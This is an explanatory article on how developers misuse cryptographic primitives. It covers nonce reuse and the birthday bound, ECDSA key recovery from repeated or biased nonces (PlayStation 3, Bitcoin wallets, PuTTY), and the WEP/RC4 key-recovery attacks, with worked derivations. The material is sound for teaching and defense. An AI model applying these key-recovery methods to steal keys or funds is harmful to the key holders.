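# Misuse of cryptographic primitives by developers who violate their usage conditions

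## What a cryptographic guarantee assumes about its user

Cryptography protects stored and transmitted information from people who could read it or tamper with it. Few programmers design the mathematics themselves, and most instead call ready-made building blocks, or primitives, from a library, such as a cipher to hide a message or a signature scheme to prove who wrote it. Researchers have attacked the common primitives for decades, and the best have no known practical weakness. But every primitive has usage conditions, which are things its user, the developer who writes the calling code, must do or avoid for the security guarantee to hold. Misuse means breaking one of these conditions, and it can remove all of the protection even when the primitive itself is sound. Misuse exposed the key Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software, and surveys of Android apps have found it in most of the apps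 they covered.

### Keys, ciphers, hashes, tags and signatures

A key is secret data that an algorithm takes as input alongside the message. Ideally it is the only secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that an encryption method should remain secure even if it falls into enemy hands, and designers still assume that the attacker knows every algorithm in use. In symmetric cryptography, the sender and the receiver hold the same key. In public-key cryptography, each party has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have.

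A block cipher uses a key to turn a fixed-size block of data into another block of the same size, and anyone who holds the key can reverse the step. AES, the usual choice, works on 128-bit (16-byte) blocks. Most messages are longer than that, so a mode of operation defines how to apply the cipher to many blocks.

A stream cipher expands the key into a keystream, a long run of pseudorandom bytes, and combines it with the message by XOR. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, so applying the same keystream again restores the message. Counter mode turns a block cipher into a stream cipher by encrypting successive numbers and using the results as keystream. Most modes also take an initialization vector (IV), a per-message input that makes the ciphertext (the encrypted message) differ each time under the same key. In many schemes the IV is a nonce, a number that the user must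 use only once with a given key.

A hash function reduces an input of any length to a short digest without using a key. Nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same digest (a collision) or recover an input from its digest. An authentication tag is a short value that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. The receiver computes it again, and a mismatch means that someone altered the message. Authenticated encryption combines a cipher with such a tag, so decryption returns either the original message or an error. A signature serves the same purpose as a tag but uses a key pair. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the public key.

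### The form of a security theorem

In *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, a chapter of his textbook *The Joy of Cryptography*, Mike Rosulek explains that cryptographers prove that "when you use this cryptographic algorithm in exactly this way", a particular guarantee holds against an adversary with stated capabilities. His example is the one-time pad, which XORs the message with a random key of the same length. For the two-bit message 01, the four possible keys 00, 01, 10 and 11 produce the ciphertexts 01, 00, 11 and 10. If the sender picks the key uniformly at random, each ciphertext has probability 1/4, whichever two-bit message is sent. An eavesdropper therefore learns nothing about the message from the ciphertext, even with unlimited computing power.

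The proof that the one-time pad is secure assumes that the sender chooses the key uniformly at random and encrypts only one message with it. If the sender uses the key twice, XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two messages, so an eavesdropper who knows one message can read the other. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover a sender who reuses a key. The Joy of Cryptography also lists questions that the proof leaves open, including how the two parties come to share a key and how a computer can generate a uniformly random value at all.

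Practical ciphers use short keys for many messages, so their theorems allow the attacker a small chance of success. Rogaway, in *Nonce-Based Symmetric Encryption*, proved one for counter mode. Write n for the block size in bits and σ for the total length, in blocks, of everything the attacker submits. Then for any attacker who never repeats a nonce,

advantage ≤ σ²/2ⁿ.

"Advantage" measures how well an attacker does in a game. The attacker sends messages, each with a nonce, to a box that either encrypts them or returns random bits of the same length, and must then say which it does. The advantage is the probability that the attacker says "encrypts" when the box encrypts, minus the probability that the attacker says "encrypts" when the box returns random bits. An advantage near zero means that the attacker can barely tell ciphertext from random bits, let alone read it.

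Rogaway's proof covers literally any attacker, but it assumes an ideal random permutation in place of the block cipher. For a real cipher, the bound must also include the chance that an attacker with a given amount of computing time can tell the cipher from the ideal permutation. Nobody has proved that this chance is small for AES, but people believe it is because years of attacks have failed.

The bound leaves a wide security margin at ordinary data volumes. For AES, n is 128. An attacker who collects 2⁴⁰ blocks, about 17.6 terabytes, has an advantage of at most 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸, or one in 281 trillion. At 2⁶⁴ blocks the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the attacker's advantage.

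In the security game, the attacker chooses the nonces and may use any pattern, including a predictable one such as counting up from zero, but may not repeat a nonce. Rogaway calls such an attacker "nonce-respecting", and the term is still used. Bozhko's *Properties of Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (AEAD) Algorithms*, a 2025 document that sets out common terminology for internet standards, defines both confidentiality and integrity against a nonce-respecting adversary. The description of an attacker is an odd place to put a rule for developers. In a real system the sender's program chooses the nonces, so the assumption holds only if that program never repeats one.

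The inequality guarantees secrecy only if the developer keeps a random key secret, uses a new nonce for every message, and encrypts well under 2⁶⁴ blocks in total. The nonce requirement is often the hardest to meet. *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption* (McGrew, 2008), the internet standard for calling such ciphers, requires devices that share a key to coordinate so that no two of them use the same nonce. If a key stays in use after a reboot, the program must also have saved its place in the nonce sequence to permanent storage. Even then, counter mode provides only secrecy. An attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. The theorem does not rule this out, and detecting it requires an authentication tag.

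### The birthday bound

A developer can avoid keeping track of old nonces by drawing each one at random from a large range and trusting that none repeats. A short calculation, used throughout cryptography, gives the probability of a repeat.

Suppose a program makes q random choices among N equally likely values. The choices form q(q−1)/2 pairs, and any given pair matches with probability 1/N. Adding these probabilities gives q(q−1)/(2N), so for large q the chance of at least one repeat is

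p ≈ q²/(2N).

The sum counts a case twice when two pairs match at once, so it is slightly too high. The error hardly matters while p is small, but the formula stops being useful as p nears 1. Repeats become likely once q is near √N. This point is called the birthday bound, after the puzzle in which 23 people are enough for a better than even chance that two share a birthday.

A server that encrypts 1,000 messages a second under one key, with a random 64-bit nonce for each, has N = 2⁶⁴ possible nonces, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. After a day, it has encrypted q = 86.4 million messages, and the probability p that a nonce has repeated is about 0.0002, or one in 5,000. After 30 days, q is 2.6 billion and p is about 0.18. Because p grows with the square of q, 30 times as many messages make a repeat about 900 times as likely. By then the server has used only about one in seven billion of the possible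 nonces, so the range looks safe to anyone who compares q with N directly. At the same rate, a 64-bit counter would not repeat for more than 500 million years, provided it never returned to an earlier value.

The same arithmetic sets the strength of hash functions, since finding a collision in an n-bit hash takes on the order of 2^(n/2) attempts (Kleppmann and Hugenroth, *Cryptography and Protocol Engineering*, Cambridge course notes, 2026). It also explains the square in Rogaway's theorem. Counter mode encrypts a different number each time, and a block cipher never maps two inputs to the same output, so the keystream blocks never repeat. Truly random blocks would begin to repeat after about 2^(n/2) of them. An attacker who knows the messages can therefore recover the keystream, check it for repeats, and conclude that the box is real if there are none.

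### Five kinds of usage condition

The conditions so far concern repetition, randomness and volume. Two other kinds come up often in real code, which require developers to carry out a check and to choose a primitive that suits the job. *CRYPTOAPI-BENCH*, by Afrose, Rahaman and Yao, lists 16 types of misuse in Java programs to test tools that search code for such errors. Some conditions account for more of these types than others.

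| Condition | What the developer must do | Misuse types listed by Afrose and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Use a fresh value each time | Constant salt (the value mixed into a password before hashing) |
| Unpredictability | Use a value that an attacker cannot guess | Constant key; constant password, for encryption or for a key store; weak random number generator; constant seed; constant IV |
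| Performing a check | Verify, and stop if verification fails | Accepting any server name; accepting any certificate; opening a secure connection without checking the name |
| Choosing the right primitive | Pick an algorithm and a strength that suit the job | Unencrypted HTTP; a mode that encrypts each block separately, so that equal blocks look equal; outdated cipher; short RSA key; broken hash; too few rounds of password hashing |
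| Limiting quantity | Replace the key before it has protected too much | None |

Some entries could go in two rows, since a constant IV is both repeated and predictable. The last row is probably empty because the tools analyze source code, which doesn't show how many messages a program will encrypt over its lifetime.

Developers confuse uniqueness with unpredictability more readily than any other two requirements, and this confusion makes cipher block chaining (CBC), an older mode that many systems still use, insecure. CBC XORs the initialization vector (IV) into the first message block and then applies the block cipher. Suppose the IV is a counter, which never repeats but is predictable. An attacker requests the encryption of a block with value 0 under IV 0, and then of a block with value 1 under IV 1. Both XORs equal 0, so the two ciphertexts are identical, and the attacker can distinguish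 real encryption from fake with two queries. In practice, someone who can predict the next IV can use the same cancellation to test a guess about an earlier message.

CBC therefore needs a random IV, while counter mode needs only one that never repeats, as the lecture slides of the American University of Beirut's *Applied Cryptography* state. Rogaway complained that books wrongly told readers they could use a counter as the IV for CBC. Encrypting the counter with the same key before using it as the IV is also insecure, and he gives an attack that again takes two queries. He shows that encrypting the counter under a second, independent key does work, with the same σ²/2ⁿ bound as counter mode. Programmers can learn little of this from a function parameter named "iv".

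Misuse has three neighbours that can do the same damage:

- A primitive is broken when the algorithm itself fails, as SHA-1 did once researchers could produce collisions for it, and then careful use does not restore what it lost.
- A coding bug makes the library compute the wrong thing, like the arithmetic error in the OpenSSL library that, as Piccolboni, Di Guglielmo and colleagues, in *CRYLOGGER*, recount, let researchers recover an entire private key.
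- Leakage through timing or power gives away secrets from a program whose outputs are all correct, for instance when it compares authentication tags byte by byte and stops at the first difference, so that an attacker can time the replies and guess the tag piece by piece.

Strictly speaking, misuse means incorrectly calling a correct library that implements a sound algorithm, but the line between misuse and broken primitives is not clear. Afrose and colleagues describe misuse as a deviation from a primitive's threat model, yet they also list programs that call SHA-1 or MD5, where the algorithm itself is broken and the developer's error was choosing it. Any count of misuse depends on whether it includes such cases.

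### Why tests miss misuse

Boneh and Shoup (2016) warn in the preface to *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* that a single programming error can leave the most secure system completely insecure, and that unit tests will not find it. This is because tests check what a program does for its legitimate users, which misuse doesn't change. If a developer sets the nonce to zero for every message, the program still correctly decrypts its own messages and those from other correct software. The receiver doesn't detect the problem either, because McGrew's standard allows decrypting with the same nonce many times and requires only the sender to avoid repeats. The standard also recommends testing randomized algorithms by encrypting a message, decrypting it and comparing the result with the original. This is a sensible way to check whether an implementation is correct, but the program with the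 zero nonce passes.

Skipped checks are worse in this respect, since the misuse can turn a failing test into a passing one. When a developer connects to a test server with an invalid certificate, the library throws an exception. Afrose and colleagues describe the common workaround, a verification function that returns "true" whatever the server's name is. The app then works with both the test server and the real one, but it would also accept an attacker's server, and developers don't test for that.

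Boneh and Shoup put the point a little too strongly, because tests can catch some violations. A test that encrypts one message twice and requires different ciphertexts will catch the zero nonce, and a test that presents a forged certificate and requires a refusal will catch the missing check. But to write either test, the developer must already know the condition, and a developer who knew it would probably not have broken it. Other violations escape even tests written by developers who know the conditions. Keys from a weak random number generator look no different from good ones. A nonce that repeats only after a reboot, when a second server starts to use the same key, or in the fourth week of heavy traffic will not repeat in a two-second test on one machine.

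## Repeated and biased random numbers in digital signatures

Counter mode can use predictable nonces such as 1, 2, 3, as long as none repeats. ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature scheme behind Bitcoin payments and many server logins, needs a nonce for each signature that is new, secret and uniformly random. If a signer breaks any of these requirements, someone who has seen only the signatures may be able to work out the private key.

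### Solving for the key

ECDSA works with points on an elliptic curve and a rule for adding them. Everyone who uses a given curve shares a starting point G, and adding up k copies of G gives the point kG. The multiples of G repeat after n steps, so the arithmetic below is done mod n, meaning that only the remainder after division by n is kept. On Bitcoin's curve, n is a 256-bit number. The private key is a number d between 1 and n − 1, and the public key is the point dG. Computing dG from d is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover d from dG.

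To sign a message with hash h, the signer picks a nonce k and computes

r = x(kG) mod n,

s = k⁻¹(h + dr) mod n.

Here x(kG) is the first coordinate of the point kG, and k⁻¹ is the number whose product with k leaves remainder 1. The signature is the pair (r, s). The difficulty of elliptic curves protects only the first equation. The second is ordinary arithmetic, in which an attacker knows r, s and h but not d or k. One equation is not enough to find two unknowns, but anyone who learns k can compute d = (sk − h)/r, where dividing by r means multiplying by r⁻¹.

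Suppose the signer uses the same k for two messages with hashes h₁ and h₂. Then r is the same in both signatures, so the repeat is visible to anyone who compares them. The attacker now has two equations, s₁k = h₁ + dr and s₂k = h₂ + dr, and still only two unknowns. Subtracting one from the other removes d, which gives

k = (h₁ − h₂)/(s₁ − s₂) mod n,

d = (s₁k − h₁)/r mod n.

As a toy example, let n = 97, d = 23 and k = 10, and assume r = 37. For h₁ = 15, h₁ + dr = 866 ≡ 90 (mod 97), so s₁ = 9 because 10 × 9 = 90. For h₂ = 60, h₂ + dr = 911 ≡ 38 (mod 97), so s₂ = 62 because 10 × 62 = 620 ≡ 38 (mod 97). The attacker sees the signatures (37, 9) and (37, 62). Since h₁ − h₂ = −45 and s₁ − s₂ = −53, the attacker solves 53k ≡ 45 (mod 97), which gives k = 10 because 530 = 5 × 97 + 45. The attacker then solves 37d ≡ 9 × 10 − 15 = 75 (mod 97), which gives d = 23 because 851 = 8 × 97 + 75. A computer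 does these divisions almost instantly even with 256-bit numbers.

Both signatures are valid, so ordinary tests miss this misuse too.

### The PlayStation 3 signing keys

Sony built the PlayStation 3 to run only software that Sony had signed. On 29 December 2010, members of a hacker group called fail0verflow told the Chaos Communication Congress in Berlin that they had computed several of the company's private keys. *Console Hacking 2010*, the slides by bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), derives the formulas above in different notation, with m for the nonce and k for the private key. The group explained to the BBC for *iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key* that Sony had written its own signing software, which used a constant where the signature algorithm requires a random number. Any two signatures made with the same private key were therefore enough to compute that key.

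According to a transcript of the Chaos Communication Congress talk *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), later filed in a lawsuit against Sony, the keys could sign the console's operating system kernel, installation packages and revocation lists, which name the software versions that a console must refuse. The team didn't have the keys for signing games or the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the kernel.

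The constant nonce was the last flaw the team used. Sony encrypted its program files, including the header that holds the signature, so the team first needed a console to decrypt them. A bug in the handling of USB devices, which a piracy dongle called PSJailbreak already exploited, let them run their own code in the kernel. From there they could have the console's security processor decrypt Sony's files, because it decrypted whatever the kernel sent. They could not read the decryption keys inside that processor until they found a second bug. One of Sony's loaders, the programs that decrypt and start other programs, copied a revocation list into protected memory using the length given in the list. An oversized list overwrote the loader with the team's own code, which read out the keys.

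Before they discuss the nonce, the slides describe the console's security as already broken for every unit sold. The BBC's article overstates the role of the cryptographic error by calling it the flaw that let the group crack the system. The private keys added the ability to produce signatures that no console could distinguish from Sony's.

A company can often recover from a leaked signing key by distributing a new public key in an update. Sony could update most of the console's software, but not the two programs at the root of the system, bootldr and metldr. Revocation didn't help either, because the console read its early programs from flash memory twice, first to run them and then to check them. An attacker could supply an old version for the first reading and the current one for the second. In January 2011 George Hotz, known for unlocking the iPhone, published what he described as the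 console's master key, without saying exactly how he had extracted it. TechSpot's *Hacker releases PlayStation 3 root key* reported that no firmware update could change that key, and a member of fail0verflow told the BBC that "the only way to fix this is to issue new hardware".

### Nonces that never repeat

A developer might conclude from Sony's mistake that nonces must differ, and start counting. If the nonces are k and k + 1, the attacker has

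s₁k = h₁ + dr₁,

s₂(k + 1) = h₂ + dr₂,

which are again two equations in two unknowns. *Breaking ECDSA with Two Affinely Related Nonces* (2025) extends this to any pair with k₂ = ak₁ + b, where the attacker knows a and b. Such a pair gives away the key even when both signatures are on the same message. In that one respect a counter is worse than a constant, since signing the same message twice with the same nonce only produces the same signature again.

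Nonces can also leak the key when they are random but come from too small a range. In the toy example, if the signer always picks k below 16, the attacker can put each of the 15 possible values into d = (9k − 15)/37 and get 15 candidates for the key instead of 96. Another signature by the same signer, with h = 20, r = 11 and s = 94, gives a second list of 15. Only 23 and 58 are on both lists, and the attacker can compare each with the public key to find that 23 is right.

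For a 256-bit key, the lists would be far too long to write out, but lattice methods find the common entry without them. Each guess at d implies a nonce for each signature, and these nonces are scattered over the whole range unless the guess is right, in which case they are all small. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the attacker can build one from the public values r, s and h in which the implied nonces appear as coordinates. The point for the right key is unusually close to the origin because all its coordinates are small. Standard algorithms for finding short vectors, such as LLL, find that point quickly if the number of dimensions is modest. The attack works even if the fixed bits are not zero and the attacker does not know them, because subtracting one signature's equation from the others cancels the bits that every nonce shares.

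As a rule of thumb, the predictable bits across all the signatures must add up to at least the length of the key. Breitner and Heninger's experiments in *Biased Nonce Sense* fit this rule well. With a 256-bit n, they recovered the key from two signatures with 128-bit nonces in 75% of attempts, and from four signatures with 190-bit nonces every time. They needed 40 signatures when the nonces were 248 bits, eight bits short of full length. Biases smaller than three or four bits were impractical to exploit, because the work grows steeply with the number of dimensions.

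These attacks need little expertise. *ECDSA*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows how to carry one out in fewer than 100 lines of Python, using the lattice algorithm as a black box. Its example is a fault in YubiKeys, small hardware devices for logging in, that made as many as 80 bits of the nonce constant and so exposed a key after five signatures. It also describes LadderLeak, an attack that uses Fourier analysis instead of a lattice and, given enough signatures, works with less than one leaked bit per nonce.

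### Keys recovered from public signatures

Blockchains publish every signature permanently, which makes bad nonces unusually easy to find, and thieves were looking for them by 2013. That August, a message to the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist (2013) reported that Android phones had produced signatures with matching r values, which let anyone compute the private key and take the money. SiliconANGLE's *Android Crypto PRNG Flaw Aided Bitcoin Thieves, Google Releases Patch* (2013) put the thefts at about $5,720. In the Android Developers Blog's *Some SecureRandom Thoughts* (2013), Google's security team traced the fault to Android, which didn't properly initialize its random number generator.

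The developers of the affected wallets had correctly asked the operating system for secure random numbers, but its generator was faulty, so their apps still broke the usage condition. Keys produced before the generator was repaired remained weak. Bitcoin.org's alert, *Android Security Vulnerability* (2013), therefore told owners to generate new addresses and move all their money to them.

The widest search for biased nonces is Breitner and Heninger's, published in 2019. They collected signatures from three cryptocurrencies and from internet-wide scans of HTTPS servers and SSH (remote login) servers. For each key with more than one signature, they looked for repeated r values and then ran lattice attacks on small random groups of signatures. The Bitcoin part alone took 38 years of processor time on about 2,000 cores.

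| Source of signatures | Signatures collected | Keys recovered from biased nonces | Keys recovered from repeated nonces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 975,560,082 | 302 | 1,296 |
| Ethereum | 311,118,952 | 1 | 3 |
| Ripple | 218,101,343 | 0 | 1 |
| SSH servers | 196,884,009 | 4 | 34 |
| HTTPS servers | 50,313,795 | 0 | 7 |

Biased nonces exposed roughly one in 134,000 of the about 40.5 million Bitcoin keys that had signed more than once. The number of exposed keys is a lower bound, since the method can't test a key with a single signature and misses slight biases. The count of keys with repeated nonces overstates the number of accidents, because 918 of the 1,296 keys repeated the nonce (n − 1)/2, a value with an unusually short r that people seem to have chosen on purpose to collect tiny leftover sums.

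A bug in one library exposed most of the 302 keys. In July 2014, an update to bitcore, a JavaScript library for Bitcoin software, set the length of the random nonces to 64 bits instead of 256. Its maintainers fixed this within a month, but signatures with 64-bit nonces kept appearing until June 2015, presumably because products built on bitcore had not adopted the new version. In total, these signatures exposed 280 keys. The developers of those products had not chosen the nonce length and had little reason to check it.

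Breitner and Heninger found about $54 in Bitcoin accounts that they could have emptied by exploiting biased nonces, but nothing in accounts that were fully exposed by repeated nonces. They infer that thieves were routinely scanning for repeated nonces but didn't yet know about the lattice attack on biased ones. The inference is plausible, but $54 is weak evidence for it.

Four years later, in *The curious case of the half-half Bitcoin ECDSA nonces*, Rowe, Breitner and Heninger searched 2.14 billion signatures for nonces that software had built by joining the first half of the message hash to the first half of the private key, d. They found 88,230 such signatures, made with 873 keys. A nonce built this way changes with every message, and an outsider can't guess it. But the only unknowns in the signing equation are the two 128-bit halves of d, so a lattice attack can usually recover the key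 from a single signature.

Those numbers are a poor measure of how often developers make this mistake, because nearly all the signatures seem to come from one thief. The transactions emptied addresses whose keys had mostly leaked in other ways, including 512 of the 893 through repeated nonces. Rowe and colleagues conclude that the thief wrote his own signing code and violated the same usage condition as many of his victims.

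### PuTTY's nine missing bits

PuTTY is a widely used program for logging in to remote computers over SSH. It computed its nonces with a hash function instead of relying on the operating system for random numbers. LRQA's *Flaw in PuTTY P-521 ECDSA signature generation leaks SSH private keys* traces this method to PuTTY's older code for DSA, the scheme on which ECDSA is based. The hash output has 512 bits, so for a curve with a 256-bit n, taking the remainder mod n leaves almost no bias. PuTTY also supported the curve P-521, for which n has 521 bits. The hash output is always smaller than this n, so taking the remainder changes nothing and the top nine bits of every nonce are zero. With uniformly random nonces, this would happen in about one in 512 signatures.

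Bäumer (2024) announced in *CVE-2024-31497* on 15 April 2024 that about 60 signatures were enough to recover a key. The rule of thumb predicts nearly the same number, since 58 signatures with nine known bits each give 522 bits. The flaw affected PuTTY versions 0.68 to 0.80 and programs that bundled PuTTY, including FileZilla and WinSCP. PuTTY's own notice rates the flaw as critical.

SSH sends signatures inside an encrypted channel, so an eavesdropper couldn't collect them, but the operator of a malicious server could if the victim logged in often enough. Developers who had used the key to sign code changes on a public site such as GitHub had published the signatures themselves. Help Net Security's *PuTTY vulnerability can be exploited to recover private keys (CVE-2024-31497)* reported that version 0.81 switched to standard deterministic signatures. The update protects only new keys, because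 anyone who already holds 60 old signatures can still compute the old key. Bäumer therefore advised users to remove every affected key from the servers that accept it.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Biased nonces may have exposed private keys at Upbit, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange from which thieves took about $30 million on 27 November 2025. Upbit's audit found that outsiders might have been able to compute private keys from the exchange's public transactions. Reports differ on whether the thieves used this flaw. SC Media's *Crypto heist against Upbit linked to private key vulnerability* attributes the theft to it, while Crowdfund Insider's *Upbit Claims Audit of Recent Hack Identified Wallet Vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that Upbit had not made that connection. A Korean expert cited by Kim (2025) suggested that the flaw was a biased nonce, but nobody has confirmed this.

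There is firmer evidence of repeated nonces on Polygon, a blockchain where automated traders have 250 milliseconds to bid for a favourable place in the order of transactions. In *Chain Reactions*, Madhwal, Seoev and colleagues (2026) found traders who used a constant nonce and pairs of traders who had used the same nonce as each other. When two wallets share a nonce, the attacker has two equations in three unknowns, which are the nonce and the two private keys. A second shared nonce makes four equations in four unknowns, so the attacker can recover both keys. An attacker who already has one wallet's key needs only one shared nonce to get the other's.

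Madhwal and colleagues give examples but no counts, so their paper doesn't show how common nonce reuse is. They believe that the traders reuse nonces to save time. That may well be the motive, but traders could sign just as fast with fresh nonces. The slow step is computing r, which depends only on the nonce k, so a trader could prepare nonces and their r values before the auction opens.

Other recent faults were in elliptic, a JavaScript library that computes each nonce from the private key and the message, so different messages should get different nonces. But elliptic converted the message to a number in one place and to a list of bytes in another. Malformed input, such as a string of digits with a minus sign in front, could produce a new number but the same bytes as an earlier message, and therefore a new h with an old k. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-vjh7-7g9h-fjfh* (2025) warns that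 an attacker who has one ordinary signature can compute the private key after getting the program to sign just one crafted message.

Version 6.6.1 fixed that fault but has another. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-848j-6mx2-7j84* (2026), every known version cuts off part of the nonce when an intermediate value begins with zeros. Under certain conditions, someone who has both the faulty signature and a correct one for the same input can derive the key, presumably because the two nonces are closely related. The advisory, last updated in February 2026, rates the severity as low and lists no fixed version. Both faults are bugs in the library, so an application developer could trigger them while using it exactly as intended.

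## How WEP misused the RC4 cipher

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, had faults in the standard itself, so every product that followed it had them. Its designers wanted it to stop outsiders from reading packets, altering them or joining the network. In 2001 researchers published practical attacks on all three protections.

WEP used RC4, a stream cipher that Ron Rivest designed in 1987. For each packet, the sender does the following:

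1. Compute a CRC-32 checksum, a four-byte value meant for detecting transmission errors, and append it to the message.
2. Choose a 24-bit IV and place it in front of the secret key, which stays the same for every packet.
3. Feed the combined key to RC4 and XOR the resulting keystream with the message and checksum.
4. Send the IV unencrypted, followed by the ciphertext.

The receiver reads the IV, generates the same keystream, decrypts the packet and compares the checksum. The standard set the secret key at 40 bits because of US export restrictions, and several manufacturers sold a "128-bit" version with 104 secret bits. The longer key hardly helped, because none of the attacks below requires trying every possible key.

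### Two packets under one keystream

The IV is there to give each packet a different keystream. If two messages P₁ and P₂ share a keystream K, XORing (⊕) their ciphertexts cancels it, as with a reused one-time pad:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

Suppose the messages are "cat" and "dog". In hexadecimal, where two digits stand for one byte, the calculation is:

| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 |
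|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 63 | 61 | 74 |
| "dog" | 64 | 6F | 67 |
| Keystream | 3A | 91 | 5C |
| Ciphertext of "cat" | 59 | F0 | 28 |
| Ciphertext of "dog" | 5E | FE | 3B |
| XOR of the ciphertexts | 07 | 0E | 13 |

An eavesdropper sees only the ciphertexts but can compute the last row, which is also the XOR of "cat" and "dog". XORing that row with a correct guess, "cat", gives "dog". The wrong guess "pig" gives "wgt", which is nonsense. But "cow", also wrong, gives "dad", so three letters are too few to show which guess is right. With longer messages, wrong guesses soon produce gibberish.

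An eavesdropper can often learn the plaintext of a WEP packet without guessing. *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, by Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, points out that packet headers and login prompts are predictable, and that an attacker can email someone on the network and wait for the message to cross the wireless link. A known message reveals the keystream for its initialization vector (IV), and that keystream decrypts other packets with the same IV. A table of keystreams for all 2²⁴ IVs would take about 24 gigabytes, regardless of key length.

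A 24-bit IV has only 16.8 million possible values. If the sender picks IVs at random, the birthday bound gives an even chance of a repeat after about 4,800 packets. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, in *Security of the WEP algorithm*, consider a busy access point (the base station of a wireless network) that constantly sends 1,500-byte packets at 11 Mbit/s. That is about 917 packets a second, so 4,800 packets take about five seconds. The time to use up every IV is

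2²⁴ × 12,000 bits ÷ 11,000,000 bits per second ≈ 18,300 seconds,

or about five hours. At that rate, no way of choosing IVs can put off the first repeat any longer. At a more realistic average of 5 Mbit/s, the IVs last just under half a day.

Some cards made IV reuse much worse. Those that Borisov and colleagues examined reset the IV to zero each time someone inserted them into a laptop and then counted up, so they used low IVs repeatedly. Most networks also used a single key for everyone, so packets from different laptops could share a keystream. Changing the key meant reconfiguring every device, and the researchers expected keys to stay in use for months.

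### How RC4's key setup leaks the key

An attacker could recover a WEP network's key even if the network never repeated an IV. RC4 has no separate input for an IV, so WEP's designers combined the IV with the secret key. RC4 therefore ran with many keys that were identical except for the three public bytes of the IV. Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir (2001), in *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4*, showed how to recover the shared bytes from the first keystream byte of each packet.

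RC4 works on a list S of the numbers 0 to 255, which starts in order, so that S[0] = 0, S[1] = 1 and so on. The key setup shuffles this list. It starts with j = 0 and, for each i from 0 to 255, computes

j ← j + S[i] + K[i]

and then swaps S[i] with S[j]. All sums are mod 256, and the key bytes K[0], K[1], … start again from the beginning when they run out. To produce the first keystream byte, RC4 looks up X = S[1] and D = S[X], swaps these two entries, and outputs S[X + D].

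In WEP, K[0], K[1] and K[2] are the IV, and K[3] is the first secret byte. The attacker waits for packets whose IV has the form (3, 255, V), where V can be anything. With V = 10 and a secret byte of 77, the first four steps are:

| i | Key byte | New j | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | S[0] = 3, S[3] = 0 |
| 1 | 255 | 3 + 1 + 255 ≡ 3 | S[1] = 0, S[3] = 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 + 2 + 10 = 15 | S[2] = 15, S[15] = 2 |
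| 3 | 77 (secret) | 15 + 1 + 77 = 93 | S[3] = 93, S[93] = 1 |

The attacker can carry out the first three steps too, since they use only the IV. The fourth step moves an entry into S[3] from a position that depends on the secret byte. If the remaining 252 steps don't change S[0], S[1] or S[3], then X = 0 and D = 3, and the first keystream byte is S[3], which is 93. The attacker's copy of the list after three steps has 93 at position 93, so in that case the fourth step must have set j to 93, and the secret byte must be 93 − 15 − 1 = 77.

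By this point i has passed all three positions, so only j can still change them. If j moves at random, the probability that it misses all three in the remaining 252 steps is (253/256)²⁵², or about 5%. If it hits any of them, the output is more or less random and points to a random key byte. Among 60 suitable packets, the correct value turns up about three times on average, while any particular wrong value turns up about 0.2 times. Fluhrer and colleagues estimate that 60 packets give a better than even chance of identifying the byte.

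Once the attacker knows K[3], IVs of the form (4, 255, V) reveal K[4] in the same way, and so on through the key. The work therefore grows in proportion to the length of the key. Trying every possible key would take 2⁶⁴ times as long for a 104-bit key as for a 40-bit one, but this attack has to find only 13 bytes instead of five.

### From millions of packets to 40,000

Many cards generated IVs with a counter whose first byte changed fastest, so the third byte, V, changed only once every 65,536 packets. Fluhrer and colleagues, who had not tried the attack on a real network, estimated that collecting 60 different values of V would take about four million packets.

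In *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP*, Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin describe how they recovered the "128-bit" key of a working network less than a week after taking up the problem. They used a $100 wireless card and had the network administrator's permission. They needed to know the first byte of each message to get the first keystream byte, and they planned to tell the common packet types apart by length. The attack failed until they noticed that both main types began with an extra header whose first byte was always AA, which made the attack easier than they had expected.

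The basic attack needed five to six million packets, which the researchers could collect in a few hours on a partly loaded network. They then cut this to about one million by using every IV that leaked information, including many outside the simple pattern above, and by checking likely keys by decrypting a packet and testing its checksum. They also exploited the memorable passwords that administrators chose. The cards they examined used the password's characters directly as key bytes, so the program tried letters, digits and punctuation first.

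In 2004 a hacker known as KoreK published an attack that needed only hundreds of thousands of packets. In 2007 Erik Tews, Ralf-Philipp Weinmann and Andrei Pyshkin, of Darmstadt University of Technology, reduced the number again by building on a relation between RC4's key and its keystream that Andreas Klein had found in 2005. Klein's relation holds for any IV, so the attacker no longer has to wait for rare ones. The attack works with ARP packets, which are short address queries with largely predictable contents. According to Vaas (2007), in *The Final Final Nail in WEPs Coffin?*, it found a 104-bit key with 50% probability from 40,000 packets and 95% from 85,000. ITPro's *Wireless security cracked in a minute* gives about 80% for 60,000 packets, and The Register (2007) puts the time for 85,000 at under two minutes.

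SSL, the predecessor of TLS, which now protects web connections, also used RC4 but was not vulnerable to the attack of Fluhrer and colleagues. As Stubblefield and colleagues explain, SSL made the RC4 key by hashing the secret and the public values with MD5 and SHA-1, so keys from different sessions had no relation an attacker could use. SSL also continued the same keystream from one packet to the next instead of running the key setup again. WEP could have blocked this attack by hashing the IV and the secret together, although its 24-bit IVs would still have repeated.

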